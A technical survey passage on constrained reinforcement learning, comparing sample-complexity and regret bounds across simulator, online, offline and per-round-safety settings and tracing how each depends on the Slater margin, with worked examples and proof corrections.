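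This restriction matters less than it seems to, because the machines alone already show that the strict rate is optimal up to logarithms at any given size of B+H. Their bound covers adaptive algorithms, and their B and H are of the same order. In the waiting problem, the agent earns nothing while it waits, although its long-run average is about 1/2, so the bias of the waiting state is about −B/2 and the bias span H is again of the same order as B. Neither construction covers problems with long transients and a small bias span, where the true rate could be lower than SA(B+H)/(ε²ζ²).

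### Linear features

A bound that grows with the number of states is useless when there are infinitely many. Linear CMDPs allow bounds that depend instead on a smaller number, d. The learner knows d numbers, called features, for each state and action, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of these features. Data about one state therefore provide information about others.

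Liu and colleagues, in their paper on linear CMDPs with a generative model, prove upper bounds of

d²/((1−γ)⁴ε²) for relaxed feasibility and

d²/((1−γ)⁶ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility.

Their learner samples only a core set of about d state-action pairs, chosen so that their features cover all directions well. Linear regression extends the estimates to every other pair. This can multiply the error by up to √(2d), so each core pair needs d times as many samples, which makes the total proportional to d². To get from the relaxed rate to the strict one, the learner multiplies its tolerance by a factor of order ζ(1−γ), as it does without features.

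The first version by Liu and colleagues only conjectured that the dependence on ζ was optimal. The version published in 2026 adds a lower bound for strict feasibility of

d²/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

Liu (2025) gives the proof in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, a master's thesis based on the same work. The proof turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with a much stricter accuracy requirement.

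The hard problem has four states. At the start, the agent chooses between a safe state, with no reward and a constraint value of b + ζ, and a loop that gives a reward of 1 and a constraint reward of u per step. In the loop, each action corresponds to a list of d − 5 signs, each plus or minus. The more signs match a hidden list, the longer the agent stays. The constant u is set so that a perfect match gives the loop a constraint value of b − ζ, so the best policy enters the loop half the time and takes the action that matches the hidden list there.

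For example, let γ = 0.99, b = 25 and ζ = 0.02, and suppose that entering the loop with the right list is worth 49.75. The best policy earns half of that, or 24.9. If the learner settles on a list that makes the stay 0.1% shorter, it would lose 0.05 without the constraint. But the shorter stay also lowers the loop's constraint value from 24.98 to about 24.955, so under the constraint the agent may enter the loop with probability at most 0.02/0.065, or about 0.31, and it earns only 15.3.

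In general, a policy that satisfies the constraint exactly and is within ε of the best reward must choose a list whose reward in the loop is within α of the best. Here α is a constant multiple of εζ/H, and H is the effective horizon. An earlier theorem for unconstrained linear problems shows that finding such a list takes at least d²H³/α² samples. Substituting for α gives d²H⁵/(ε²ζ²).

Liu gives explicit ranges for this theorem: γ at least 7/12, ε below 0.002, δ at most 0.08 and ζ below about 0.021, in raw units. For γ = 0.99, the last condition means a normalized margin below about 0.0002, so the theorem covers only very tight constraints. It also allows thresholds between H/2 and H, but this range needs correcting. The stay in the loop is only about H/2 steps long, so for small differences between lists u would have to be between about 1 and 2, although constraint rewards may not exceed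 1. A threshold of H/4 keeps u below 1 and changes only the constants. (The proof also drops a factor of 2 at one step, with no effect on the rate.)

The upper and lower bounds agree on d, ε and ζ but differ by one factor of the horizon H. The relaxed rate has the same gap, because the lower bound for unconstrained linear problems is d²H³/ε², so the margin does not cause it. Liu traces the gap to regression that weights all samples equally. For unconstrained linear problems, an algorithm that weights samples by their estimated variance achieves H³ dependence. But the right weights and the right core set depend on the reward, and the primal-dual method changes its combined reward r + λc in every iteration. The learner would have to collect new data each time, which would require more samples than the better weighting saves.

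When every state-action pair has its own feature, the extrapolation problem does not arise. The same framework then gives the familiar rates SAH³/ε² and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), at least for ε up to a constant multiple of 1/H².

### Online access and a borrowed lower bound

Liu and colleagues (2026) say their strict rate of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes for online CMDPs matches the lower bound, but Vaswani and colleagues proved that bound for discounted problems with a simulator.

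The simulator lower bound partly carries over to online access. A learner with a simulator can run any online algorithm by querying the simulator one step at a time to generate episodes. If some online algorithm needed fewer transitions than the simulator bound requires, that bound would be false.

The other part is a change of units. Liu and colleagues write, without proof, that SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) "translates to" SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for episodic problems. The discounted theorem counts transitions, but their upper bound counts episodes of H transitions each. In transitions, the upper bound is SAH⁶/(ε²ζ²).

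It is possible to fill in the missing argument, but the result is weaker. Take one of the hard discounted problems, multiply the rewards at step t by γ^t, and end the episode after about H log(H²/(εζ)) steps, where H is the effective horizon. The rewards after the cutoff add up to at most εζ/H. A policy that reaches the constraint threshold within the episode also reaches it in the original problem, because constraint rewards are never negative. Having to reach it early costs at most about ε in reward, by the sensitivity lemma. An episodic learner can therefore solve the discounted problem with a tolerance of order ε, so it needs at least SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) transitions, up to logarithms. Dividing by the length of an episode gives

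SAH⁴/(ε²ζ²) episodes.

Online learners therefore cannot avoid the 1/ζ² growth either. But the lower bound derived from the discounted theorem is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of H, the episode length. It also requires that theorem's conditions, such as a small ε and a threshold of order H.

The missing factor probably arises because transitions in the online model depend on the step, so the learner must estimate SAH distributions instead of SA. Liu and colleagues cite a lower bound of SAH³/ε² episodes, or SAH⁴/ε² transitions, for unconstrained problems. Replacing 1/(1−γ) with H and transitions with episodes happens to give the right unconstrained rate, because the extra distributions add a factor of H and counting episodes removes one.

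The same may be true under strict feasibility. A proof would need a family of problems in which the better action has an advantage at only one step of the episode, so that the learner has to check every step separately. The discounted family cannot meet this requirement because its transitions are the same at every step.

### Fixed datasets

Sometimes the learner has to work with existing data, for example because testing new policies on a physical robot could damage it. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, study this case for discounted problems with I constraints. How much the learner can do depends on how well the data cover the optimal policy, which they measure with a coefficient C*. Roughly, for some optimal policy, each state-action pair's share of the policy's visits is at most C* times its share of the data. If the data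 lack a pair that every optimal policy uses, C* is infinite.

They prove a lower bound of

min{SA, S+I}·C*/((1−γ)³ε²)

samples and give an algorithm that achieves zero violation with one more factor of 1/(1−γ). The term S+I comes from the linear program over occupancy measures, which always has a solution with at most S+I positive entries. With one constraint, the learner therefore needs good data on only S+1 pairs.

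Unlike the results above, neither rate contains the margin, but the upper bound leaves it out because it treats the normalized margin φ as a known constant. The algorithm still depends on φ. It tightens each constraint by a small amount κ, which reduces the reward by order κ/φ, and it searches for dual variables whose sum can be as large as 8/φ.

A rough calculation suggests that the full bound grows like 1/φ². As in the algorithm of Bai and colleagues, the error in reward grows with the search range, so after N samples it is proportional to 1/(φ√N). The error in the constraint is proportional to 1/√N, because a cap well above the true dual variable penalizes violations more heavily. Setting κ to cover this error lowers the reward by another 1/(φ√N). To keep the total below ε, N has to be proportional to 1/(φ²ε²). Chen and colleagues take the idea of tightening the constraints from Bai and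 colleagues, whose bound also grows like 1/φ².

At least this much growth is necessary, by the same simulation argument as for online learning. A learner with a simulator can create a dataset that covers all state-action pairs evenly and give it to any offline algorithm. If the algorithm guarantees a near-optimal policy with zero violation, the size of that dataset is subject to the simulator lower bound of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), or SAH³/(ε²φ²) in terms of the normalized margin. Any bound for exact satisfaction from fixed data must therefore depend on the margin. But the argument covers only evenly spread data, so it does not determine how the margin and C* combine when coverage is uneven.

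Chen and colleagues also prove that offline algorithms can't guarantee zero violation without Slater's condition. To see why, suppose the constraint threshold is 0 and there are two actions. In one problem, the first action has a constraint value of 0 and the second has a value of −η. In the other problem, the values are swapped. The only acceptable policy in each problem is always to choose the action with value 0, so any mixture of the two actions fails in both. For a dataset of any size, η can be small enough that the data hardly distinguish the two problems, and the learner then fails in at least one of them about half of the time. The example rules out any finite guarantee at zero margin, but it doesn't determine how fast the difficulty grows as the margin shrinks.

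Fixed data also change the relevant margin, because the algorithm considers only policies that visit each state-action pair at most ψ times as often as the data do, where ψ ≥ C*. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that Slater's condition holds within this restricted class.

Suppose the records come from a warehouse robot that already follows the best policy for a required uptime of 8, with 2 discounted fast steps and 6 slow ones. C* is then 1, and with ψ = 1 the class contains only that policy, which has no slack. With ψ = 1.25 the robot can take up to 7.5 slow steps, which raises its uptime to 8.75 and gives a margin of 0.75. The full margin of 2 requires always moving slowly, and that policy is in the class only if ψ is at least 1.67. If the number of samples grows in proportion to ψ/φ², raising ψ from 1.25 to 1.67 multiplies it by 1.33 because coverage is weaker and divides it by about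 7 because the margin is larger. Records of a policy more cautious than the optimal one can therefore be more useful than records of the optimal policy itself.

It is less clear whether the margin matters for fixed data under relaxed feasibility. Liu notes that *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* has a relaxed bound that depends quadratically on the Slater constant and as d³ on the number of features. Liu considers the dependence on the margin unnecessary because a learner with a simulator can avoid it. This is a good reason to suspect that the dependence comes from the method, but it isn't a proof, because a learner with fixed data can't choose what to sample.

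### The settings side by side

The table omits constants and logarithms. H is the bias span in the average-reward row, the episode length in the online row and the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) elsewhere. The online row is in units of episodes, and the others are in transitions.

| Setting | Relaxed rate | Strict upper bound | Strict lower bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, simulator | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) | None for thresholds of order H |
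| Average reward, simulator | SA(B+H)/ε², with the variance condition | SA(B+H)/(ε²ζ²), with the variance condition | SAH/(ε²ζ²) for any algorithm; SA(B+H)/(ε²ζ²) for balanced sampling | Long transients with a small bias span |
| Linear features, simulator | d²H⁴/ε² | d²H⁶/(ε²ζ²) | d²H⁵/(ε²ζ²) | One factor of H |
| Online episodes | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) | SAH⁴/(ε²ζ²), from the discounted bound | One factor of H |
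| Fixed dataset, discounted | At least SC*H³/ε², from unconstrained problems | min{SA, S+I}·C*H⁴/ε², with the margin treated as a constant | min{SA, S+I}·C*H³/ε²; also SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for evenly spread data | One factor of H, and how the margin combines with C* |

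## Regret lower bounds when total violation must stay small

The bounds so far apply to the policy the learner finally returns. A robot that trains on the job also earns reward and violates constraints while it learns, and its owner may care about the totals. If the total violation over T rounds is allowed to grow like √T, a learner can keep its total reward loss to order √T whatever the Slater margin ζ is. If the total violation must stay well below √T, every algorithm loses reward of order √T/ζ on some problems.

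### Regret and two kinds of violation

Each round is one episode, in which the learner follows a policy π_t. Three totals describe how well it does over T rounds:

- Regret is the sum of V* − V_r(π_t), the reward lost during learning.
- Signed violation is the sum of b − V_c(π_t), or zero if that sum is negative. Rounds that exceed the threshold cancel out rounds that miss it.
- Positive violation is the sum of max(0, b − V_c(π_t)). Rounds that exceed the threshold count as zero and cancel nothing.

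Suppose the warehouse robot starts every day in working order. Over 1,000 days, the learner makes it always move fast on 400 and always move slowly on the other 600. The average uptime is 8 and the average reward is 3.2, so the regret and the signed violation are both zero. But the robot misses its required uptime by 3 on every fast day, so the positive violation is 1,200.

Primal-dual algorithms can easily produce such sequences because they switch between policies as λ moves up and down. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* that positive violation can grow in proportion to T even when signed violation is zero. The reverse can't happen, since signed violation is never larger than positive violation.

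Signed violation suits a budget, such as a limit on average power consumption, but it is a poor measure of accidents. As Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues argue in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2025), avoiding a later collision doesn't undo an earlier crash.

### Regret without the margin

Stradi and colleagues constrain expected cost to be at most α. Costs come from a fixed distribution, but rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round, so regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Their algorithm SV-OPS (Sublinear Violation Optimistic Policy Search) keeps both regret and positive violation to order HS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, where H is the episode length. It requires only that some policy satisfies the constraint, so the margin may be zero.

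In each round, SV-OPS does the following:

1. It follows the current policy for one episode and records the rewards, costs and transitions.
2. For every state and action it computes the average observed cost ĉ and a confidence width w, which is proportional to 1/√N after N visits. With high probability, the true cost is within w of ĉ.
3. It shifts its occupancy measure toward states and actions that appear to earn more.
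4. It moves the result to the nearest occupancy measure that is possible under some plausible transition probabilities and has a total cost of at most α, counting each cost as ĉ − w.

The set of permitted policies in the last step is optimistic because ĉ − w is almost certainly no higher than the true cost. Any policy that satisfies the true constraint therefore also satisfies the optimistic one. The best feasible policy stays in the set in every round, however poor the cost estimates are, so the learner can compete with it much as it would in an unconstrained problem.

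But the set also contains some policies that exceed the cap. If a policy's total cost, computed with ĉ − w, is at most α, then its true cost is at most α plus twice the widths of the states and actions it visits, plus an error from the estimated transitions. The widths shrink like 1/√N, and 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is at most 2√T, so the total overshoot is of order √T. This bound applies to positive violation because it limits the overshoot in each round before summing.

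After dividing by T, average regret and average violation both fall like 1/√T, so both are below ε after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², with no dependence on ζ. As with relaxed feasibility, ζ drops out because the learner may miss the constraint slightly and so never has to aim on the safe side of the threshold.

*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) also achieves regret and positive violation of order √T without Slater's condition when the costs come from a fixed distribution. The paper compares this with bounds of order min{√T/ζ², T^(3/4)}. For T = 100 million, that minimum is a million whenever the margin ζ is 0.1 or smaller, while √T is 10,000.

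### Two environments that force a choice

Stradi and colleagues also prove that the margin comes back when the learner has to violate less. Their theorem concerns two problems, each with a single state and a single constraint. Suppose that in one of them an algorithm's violation is o(√T), which means that it grows more slowly than √T, with probability at least 1 − p. Then in the other its regret is at least of order √T/ζ with probability at least 3/4 − p. (The remark after the theorem applies it to algorithms with o(√T) regret, but the proof needs small violation, not small regret.)

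Both problems have two arms and a cap of 1/2 on expected cost. They differ only in the cost of the arm that pays.

| | Reward | Expected cost, over-cap environment | Expected cost, at-cap environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying arm | 1/2 | 1/2 + g | 1/2 |
| Safe arm | 0 | 1/2 − ζ | 1/2 − ζ |

The Slater margin is ζ in both environments, and g is a small gap. If the learner plays the safe arm with probability q in some round, its expected cost in the over-cap environment exceeds the cap by g − (g + ζ)q. Let N be the sum of these probabilities over all T rounds. The total excess is Tg − (g + ζ)N, and to keep it at or below V the learner needs

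N ≥ (Tg − V)/(g + ζ).

In the at-cap environment the paying arm satisfies the constraint by itself, so the best policy always plays it and every play of the safe arm loses 1/2. A learner that can't tell the environments apart has to play the safe arm in both, and its regret in the at-cap environment is

Regret = N/2 ≥ (Tg − V)/(2(g + ζ)).

The last step is to choose g small enough that the learner cannot reliably tell the environments apart. Each observation of the rewarding arm's cost contributes about 2g² to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. With g = 1/(4√T), the divergence over all T rounds is at most about 1/8. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs between the environments by at most √(1/16) = 1/4, which is why the theorem has 3/4 in place of 1.

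With this gap, Tg is √T/4. If V is at most √T/8 and ζ is at least g, the regret is at least √T/(32ζ). The table lists values from the inequality for a million rounds, where g is 0.00025.

| Margin ζ | Share of safe plays needed for zero violation | Regret with zero violation | Regret with a total violation of 125 | Regret with a total violation of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25% | 1,247 | 623 | 0 |
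| 0.01 | 2.4% | 12,195 | 6,098 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 20% | 100,000 | 50,000 | 0 |

Even a tiny total violation, 250 over a million rounds, lets the learner play the rewarding arm every round with no regret in either environment. SV-OPS would allow this because, with δ = 0.01, its confidence width for that arm is still about 0.009 after a million plays, so the arm's cost appears to be within the cap in both environments.

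As under strict feasibility, the learner loses reward because it guards against its uncertainty about the constraint. It loses only about g/(2ζ) per round, but the uncertainty lasts for all T rounds, so the losses add up to √T/(8ζ).

This version of the argument differs slightly from the published one. Stradi and colleagues infer a minimum probability of playing the safe arm in every round, which doesn't follow from a limit on the total violation, and they use a divergence of g² instead of 2g². Summing over rounds first and choosing a slightly smaller g fixes both problems and changes only the constants.

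The calculation also gives a slightly stronger result than the theorem. The total excess is a signed sum, so the lower bound holds even if slack in some rounds can cancel violations in others. The bound also applies to any total violation up to √T/8, not only o(√T). If the margin is zero, a learner that stays within this limit has regret of at least T/4, so it never gets close to the best policy. The two results leave the best possible regret unknown when total violation is between √T/8 and the violation bound of SV-OPS, which has larger constants and a logarithmic factor.

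### How close algorithms come to the bound

For signed violation, an earlier algorithm already had the right dependence on the margin. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that sees a context and picks an arm in each round. Its primal-dual algorithm adds an amount of order 1/√t to the observed cost in round t, so it aims below the cap. This tightening lowers the best achievable reward in each round by at most its size divided by ζ, which adds up to order √T/ζ over T rounds. In return, the expected signed violation is zero after an initial phase.

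The paper leaves open whether the dependence on ζ is sharp. The two environments show that it is, up to a logarithmic factor, for the part of the bound that grows with √T. The learner in that paper sees the costs of all arms before it chooses, but this gives it no advantage here because the calculation above already allows for one observation of the rewarding arm per round. The logarithm is needed because the guarantee concerns expected violation, so a few very cautious runs could offset many careless ones. Shrinking g by a factor of order √log T makes even such rare runs about equally likely in both environments.

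The initial phase depends much more strongly on the margin. With one constraint, the theorem guarantees zero violation after about 26 million rounds for ζ = 0.1 and after about 78 billion for ζ = 0.01. The phase may be far shorter in practice. In a simulation based on hospital data, the algorithm assigned patients to wards under limits on capacity, fairness and nursing resources, and the violations reached zero after 32, 50 and 54 rounds.

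Positive violation is harder to keep small. Stradi and colleagues give an algorithm, CV-OPS, that first searches for a policy with some slack and then mixes it with the policies SV-OPS would choose. Its positive violation stays below a constant of order 1/ζ⁴ however long it runs. For margins below 1, its regret bound is of order √T/ζ², plus a constant of order 1/ζ⁴. The lower bound multiplies √T by only 1/ζ, so either the algorithm or the lower bound can be improved.

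### From regret to numbers of rounds

A regret of √T/ζ looks milder than the 1/ζ² in the sample complexity of strict feasibility, but the two are the same rate in different units. If the total loss is of order √T/ζ, the average loss per round is of order 1/(ζ√T). Bringing that average down to ε takes

T of order 1/(ε²ζ²)

rounds. Halving the margin doubles the regret for a fixed number of rounds, or quadruples the number of rounds for a fixed average loss.

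The two environments also give a lower bound on sample complexity directly. A regret lower bound doesn't generally imply one, since a learner can play badly while it gathers data and still return a good policy. If the gap g is 4εζ, a policy that satisfies the cap in the over-cap environment has to play the safe arm with probability about 4ε, which loses about 2ε in the at-cap environment. To satisfy the cap in the first environment and avoid this loss in the second, the learner has to tell them apart, which takes on the order of 1/g², or 1/(ε²ζ²), samples.

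A conversion in the opposite direction extends the regret bound beyond a single state. Suppose an online learner finishes T episodes with no signed violation. It can then return a mixture of all its policies, which satisfies the constraint exactly and loses Regret/T in reward. The simulator lower bound for strict feasibility, converted to episodes, is SAH⁴/(ε²ζ²). Substituting Regret/T for ε and solving for the regret gives at least

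√(SAH⁴T)/ζ

up to logarithms. This holds only for large T and under the conditions of the simulator bound, such as a threshold of order H.

### When the safe option costs little

Caution adds so much regret in the two environments because the safe arm earns nothing. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (Genalti, Stradi and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the case where the safest option is nearly as good as the best one. Its setting is a bandit with A arms, where the learner incurs losses instead of earning rewards and the losses may change arbitrarily. The learner is given the safest strategy and its costs at the start, and must satisfy the constraints in every round with high probability.

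Two numbers describe a sequence of losses. The best permitted strategy has an average loss of at most ω per round, and the loss of the safest strategy differs from that of the best one by at most Δ, as a root mean square. On some sequence of this kind, the expected regret of every algorithm is at least of order

Δ√T/ζ + √(ωT).

The proof uses one safe arm and two rewarding arms. In one environment, both rewarding arms exceed the cap by 1/(6√T), so the learner must sometimes play the safe arm. It can't distinguish this environment from others in which the rewarding arms are exactly at the cap, so it plays the safe arm there too, and each play adds an extra Δ/2 of regret. Together these plays add regret of order Δ√T/ζ. In the environments at the cap, either rewarding arm may be better by an amount of order √(ω/T), which is too small for the learner to detect. This adds √(ωT) to the regret,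 the same as in a bandit without constraints.

Ignoring constants, for a million rounds with ζ = 0.01 and ω = 0.25, the constraint contributes 100,000Δ to the regret lower bound and the ordinary difficulty of learning contributes 500, so the constraint contributes more when Δ exceeds 0.005. The ratio Δ/ζ corresponds to the sharper bound on the dual variable, (V* − V_r(π_c))/ζ.

Genalti and colleagues prove an upper bound of order AΔ√T/ζ + √(AωT)/ζ. Its dependence on Δ matches the lower bound, but the ω term has an extra factor of 1/ζ, which they conjecture a better analysis could remove. Their proof also produces a term of order A/ζ⁶ that the final statement omits. This term hardly grows with T, but its coefficient is 55,296, so at ζ = 0.1 the term exceeds 50 billion and dominates the bound for any realistic number of rounds.

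The proof of the lower bound uses safety in every round only to show that the learner plays the safe arm often enough in total, so a total violation well below √T would give the same result. If violation of order √(AT) is acceptable, another algorithm in the paper has regret of order √(AωT), without a factor of 1/ζ. Requiring safety in every round also introduces the baseline margin d, the slack of the policy that the learner knows to be safe at the start. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) distinguishes d from the Slater margin. Genalti and colleagues assume that the known policy is the safest one, which makes the two margins equal.

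### Why primal-dual regret bounds contain the margin

Many primal-dual algorithms have regret bounds with a factor of 1/ζ even though they allow violation to grow like √T or faster. The lower bound doesn't apply to these algorithms, so it doesn't explain the factor in their regret bounds.

In the combined reward r + λc, these algorithms multiply errors in the constraint value by up to U, the cap on λ, which is of order H/ζ. Let E be the total estimation error over all rounds. A typical analysis shows that, for some constant C,

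Regret + λ × Violation ≤ C(1 + U)E, for every λ from 0 to U,

where the violation is signed. Setting λ = 0 gives a regret bound that contains U and therefore 1/ζ. SV-OPS doesn't have this problem because it never adds constraint values to rewards. An error in a constraint value changes which policies it may choose but not how it ranks them.

The same inequality gives a violation bound without the margin. As in the analysis with a simulator, regret is at least −λ* × Violation. (*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) has a version for average rewards, with additional terms of order √T.) Setting λ = U therefore gives

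(U − λ*) × Violation ≤ C(1 + U)E.

If U is at least 2 and at least 2λ*, as is standard, the violation is at most 3CE. The factor U cancels, so a violation bound of this kind need not contain 1/ζ even if the regret bound does.

For finitely many states and a fixed cost distribution, SV-OPS shows that the factor in the regret is also avoidable. A primal-dual method may be able to avoid it while keeping λ. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) adds a regularizer to the dual variable's update, which keeps the variable from growing too large without requiring a margin. When constraints are drawn from a fixed distribution, the method's expected regret is of order √T and its expected violation is of order √T log T. The result doesn't apply directly to CMDPs, because the learner in convex optimization doesn't have to learn transition probabilities.

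In other settings the question is open:

- If the constraints change over time, SV-OPS doesn't apply, because it averages past costs. The master algorithm in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) has guarantees that assume Slater's condition, and 1/ζ appears in the regret proof.
- For average rewards with linear features, *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) establishes strong duality without Slater's condition. The online algorithm still relies on the condition to bound the dual variable.
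- For episodic problems with known linear features, the low-rank paper by Liu and colleagues lists an earlier bound of order √T/ζ for both regret and violation. SV-OPS doesn't show that this is avoidable, since its own bound grows with the number of states.

### Learning the features as well

The problem is harder still when the learner has to discover the features itself. In a low-rank CMDP, the transition probabilities depend on d unknown features of each state and action. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues has regret and signed violation of order

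H³d²A^(3/2)T^(3/4)/ζ.

The power of T is larger than usual because the error in the learned features shrinks only like t^(−1/4). The cap on the dual variable multiplies that error by a factor of order H/ζ. Bringing the average loss below ε takes on the order of 1/(ε⁴ζ⁴) rounds, so halving the margin ζ multiplies the number of rounds by 16, compared with 4 under a √T bound.

The factor in the violation bound is an artifact of the proof, since the cancellation described above applies here too. It is not known whether the regret bound needs the factor, because nobody has proved a matching lower bound. The two-arm argument doesn't provide one, because it requires violation below order √T and this algorithm allows T^(3/4). Any fixed problem with few states and known features would also fail to provide one, because SV-OPS would solve it with less violation and no dependence on the margin. A lower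 bound would have to exploit the difficulty of finding the features.

Zhou and colleagues study almost the same problem with two algorithms, and the margin appears in a different place in each algorithm's bounds. The table omits logarithms and all factors except T and ζ.

| Algorithm | Violation measured | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, low-rank | Signed | T^(3/4)/ζ | T^(3/4)/ζ as stated, T^(3/4) after cancellation |
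| Zhou and colleagues, signed version | Signed | √T/ζ | √T |
| Zhou and colleagues, positive version | Positive | T^(3/4) | √T/ζ + 1/ζ⁴ |

(The rates of Zhou and colleagues are for the policies that the algorithm returns in each round. Counting the exploratory actions raises them to T^(3/4) for the signed version and T^(7/8) for the positive one. Their own comparison table omits the margin, which appears only in the theorems.)

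The positive version caps the dual variable at T^(1/4) instead of a multiple of 1/ζ. This removes the regret's dependence on ζ but increases the regret by a factor of T^(1/4). The cap is also too low for small T, since it exceeds 2/ζ only when T is above 16/ζ⁴, which probably explains the 1/ζ⁴ in the violation. The relaxed algorithm with a simulator also had a cap that didn't depend on ζ, but there a large cap only increased computation.

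An optimistic constraint set might remove the margin from the bounds in both columns. Zhou and colleagues prove an error bound for constraint values that holds for every policy the algorithm considers, and SV-OPS relies on much the same property. A learner could estimate the features, treat a policy as feasible if it could satisfy the constraint within the error bound, and pick the feasible policy with the highest optimistic reward. Errors in the constraint estimates would then not add to the regret. Neither paper analyses such an algorithm, so this remains a conjecture.

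The experiments of Liu and colleagues can't settle the matter either. Their test problem limits the expected total cost to 1, and the agent can always stay where it is at no cost, so the margin equals the full limit in every run. In the eight-step version, the estimated regret was 15,382 after 15,552 episodes, or almost 1 per episode, and the agent can earn at most 1 per episode. The regret was still growing nearly in proportion to the number of episodes, so it was too early to tell whether the margin affects the long-run rate.

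## The cost of satisfying the constraint in every round

A limit on total violation still lets a learner break the constraint badly in a few early rounds. A stricter rule allows no violation in any round. Under this rule, regret depends on both the Slater margin ζ and the baseline margin d, which is the slack of the safe policy known at the start. On some problems, every algorithm that follows the rule has regret of at least order √T/ζ + 1/(dζ) over T rounds.

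### Why the learner needs a safe policy at the start

Suppose a bandit has two arms and a cap of 0.5 on expected cost. One arm costs 0.4 and the other 0.8, but the learner doesn't know which is which. To stay within the cap, it has to play the 0.4 arm at least 75% of the time, and no first-round policy does that in both cases. The Slater margin is 0.1, so a safe policy with slack exists, but the learner can't find it without risking a violation.

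Bernasconi and others showed in 2022 (cited by Stradi and colleagues) that without further assumptions, no learner can be safe in every round and also have regret that grows more slowly than T, even in simple bandits. The usual remedy is to give the learner one safe policy. This might be a "do-nothing" policy or the strategy a company already uses, as Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) suggest in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*. Bounds on the unknown quantities can also provide a starting point. In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019), the learner begins with a small set of actions that are safe for every parameter value within those bounds.

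"Safe in every round" usually means that the policy's expected cost is within the cap in each round. The learner can therefore occasionally play an arm that is over the cap, as long as the policy also gives enough probability to lower-cost arms. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that if every arm played had to be within the cap, learning would be impossible in an ordinary multi-armed bandit, because playing the safe arm provides no information about the others.

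### How the baseline margin limits exploration

Let α be the cap, so that the baseline policy costs α − d. The learner wants to try another policy whose cost, as far as it knows, could be as high as w, which is above α. If it follows the new policy with probability p and the baseline otherwise, the expected cost is at most pw + (1 − p)(α − d). This is within the cap when

p ≤ d/(d + w − α)

For small d, the amount of exploration allowed is roughly proportional to d. At d = 0 the learner can't try the new policy at all, so it never gets the data that might show that the policy is safe.

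The warehouse robot has to reach an uptime of 8. If its owner knows a policy with an uptime of 8.1, d is 0.1. An untested policy might break the robot on the first step, which would give an uptime of 1, so the learner can follow it with probability at most 0.1/7.1, or 1.4%. If the owner knew that always moving slowly gives an uptime of 10, d would be 2 and the limit would be 2/9, or 22%.

Collecting data lowers w, which relaxes the limit. Once the learner knows that always moving fast gives an uptime of 5, it can mix that policy with the original baseline and use it with probability 0.1/3.1, or 3.2%. Mixing it with the slow policy instead raises the probability to 40%, which is optimal. A learner with a weak baseline should therefore look for a safer one, but the weak baseline tightly limits that search.

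### A lower bound for linear contextual bandits

Pacchiano and colleagues study linear contextual bandits. In each round the learner gets a set of actions, and the expected reward and cost of each action are linear in its d′ features. Rewards are at most 1. Every action the learner takes must have an expected cost of at most τ. The learner knows a safe action with reward r₀ and cost c₀, so the baseline margin d is τ − c₀.

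They prove that for every algorithm there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least the larger of

d′√T/(8e²) and (1 − r₀)/(21(τ − c₀)²)

provided that T is at least 168e/(1 − r₀) times this bound. The first expression comes from linear bandits without a constraint. The second is the cost of safety, and it doesn't grow with T. It is large when the safe action earns little and has little slack.

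The proof of the second expression uses a multi-armed bandit, where an "action" is a probability mixture of arms. Mixtures have linear rewards and costs, so this is a special case of the linear problem. The table shows the arms for r₀ = 0.3. The problem has two versions, which differ only in the cost of the uncertain arm. (With more than four features, the proof adds arms that look like the uncertain arm in the expensive version.)

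| Arm | Reward | Cost, expensive version | Cost, cheap version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.3 | τ − d | τ − d |
| Top | 1.0 | τ + 2d | τ + 2d |
| Spare | 0.2 | τ − d | τ − d |
| Uncertain | 0.6 | τ + 2d | τ − d |

In the high-cost version, the best policy plays the safe arm two thirds of the time and the top arm one third, for a reward of 0.533. It never plays the uncertain arm, because the top arm has the same cost and earns 0.4 more. A learner that plays the safe arm less than half the time loses at least 0.017 per round.

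In the version where the uncertain arm is as safe as the safe arm, it earns twice as much. A learner that plays the safe arm at least half the time loses at least 0.15 per round on average.

An algorithm with low regret in both versions has to play the safe arm most of the time in one and seldom in the other, so it has to find out which version it is in. Only plays of the uncertain arm give information about this. Each such play returns a cost with noise of variance 1, and the two possible means differ by 3d, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 9d²/2 per play. Telling the versions apart requires a total divergence of at least 1/2, and therefore at least 1/(9d²) plays of the uncertain arm on average. In the higher-cost version, each of these plays loses 0.4.

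With d = 0.01, the learner has to play the uncertain arm at least 1,111 times on average, which causes regret of at least 444. Halving the margin quadruples both lower bounds.

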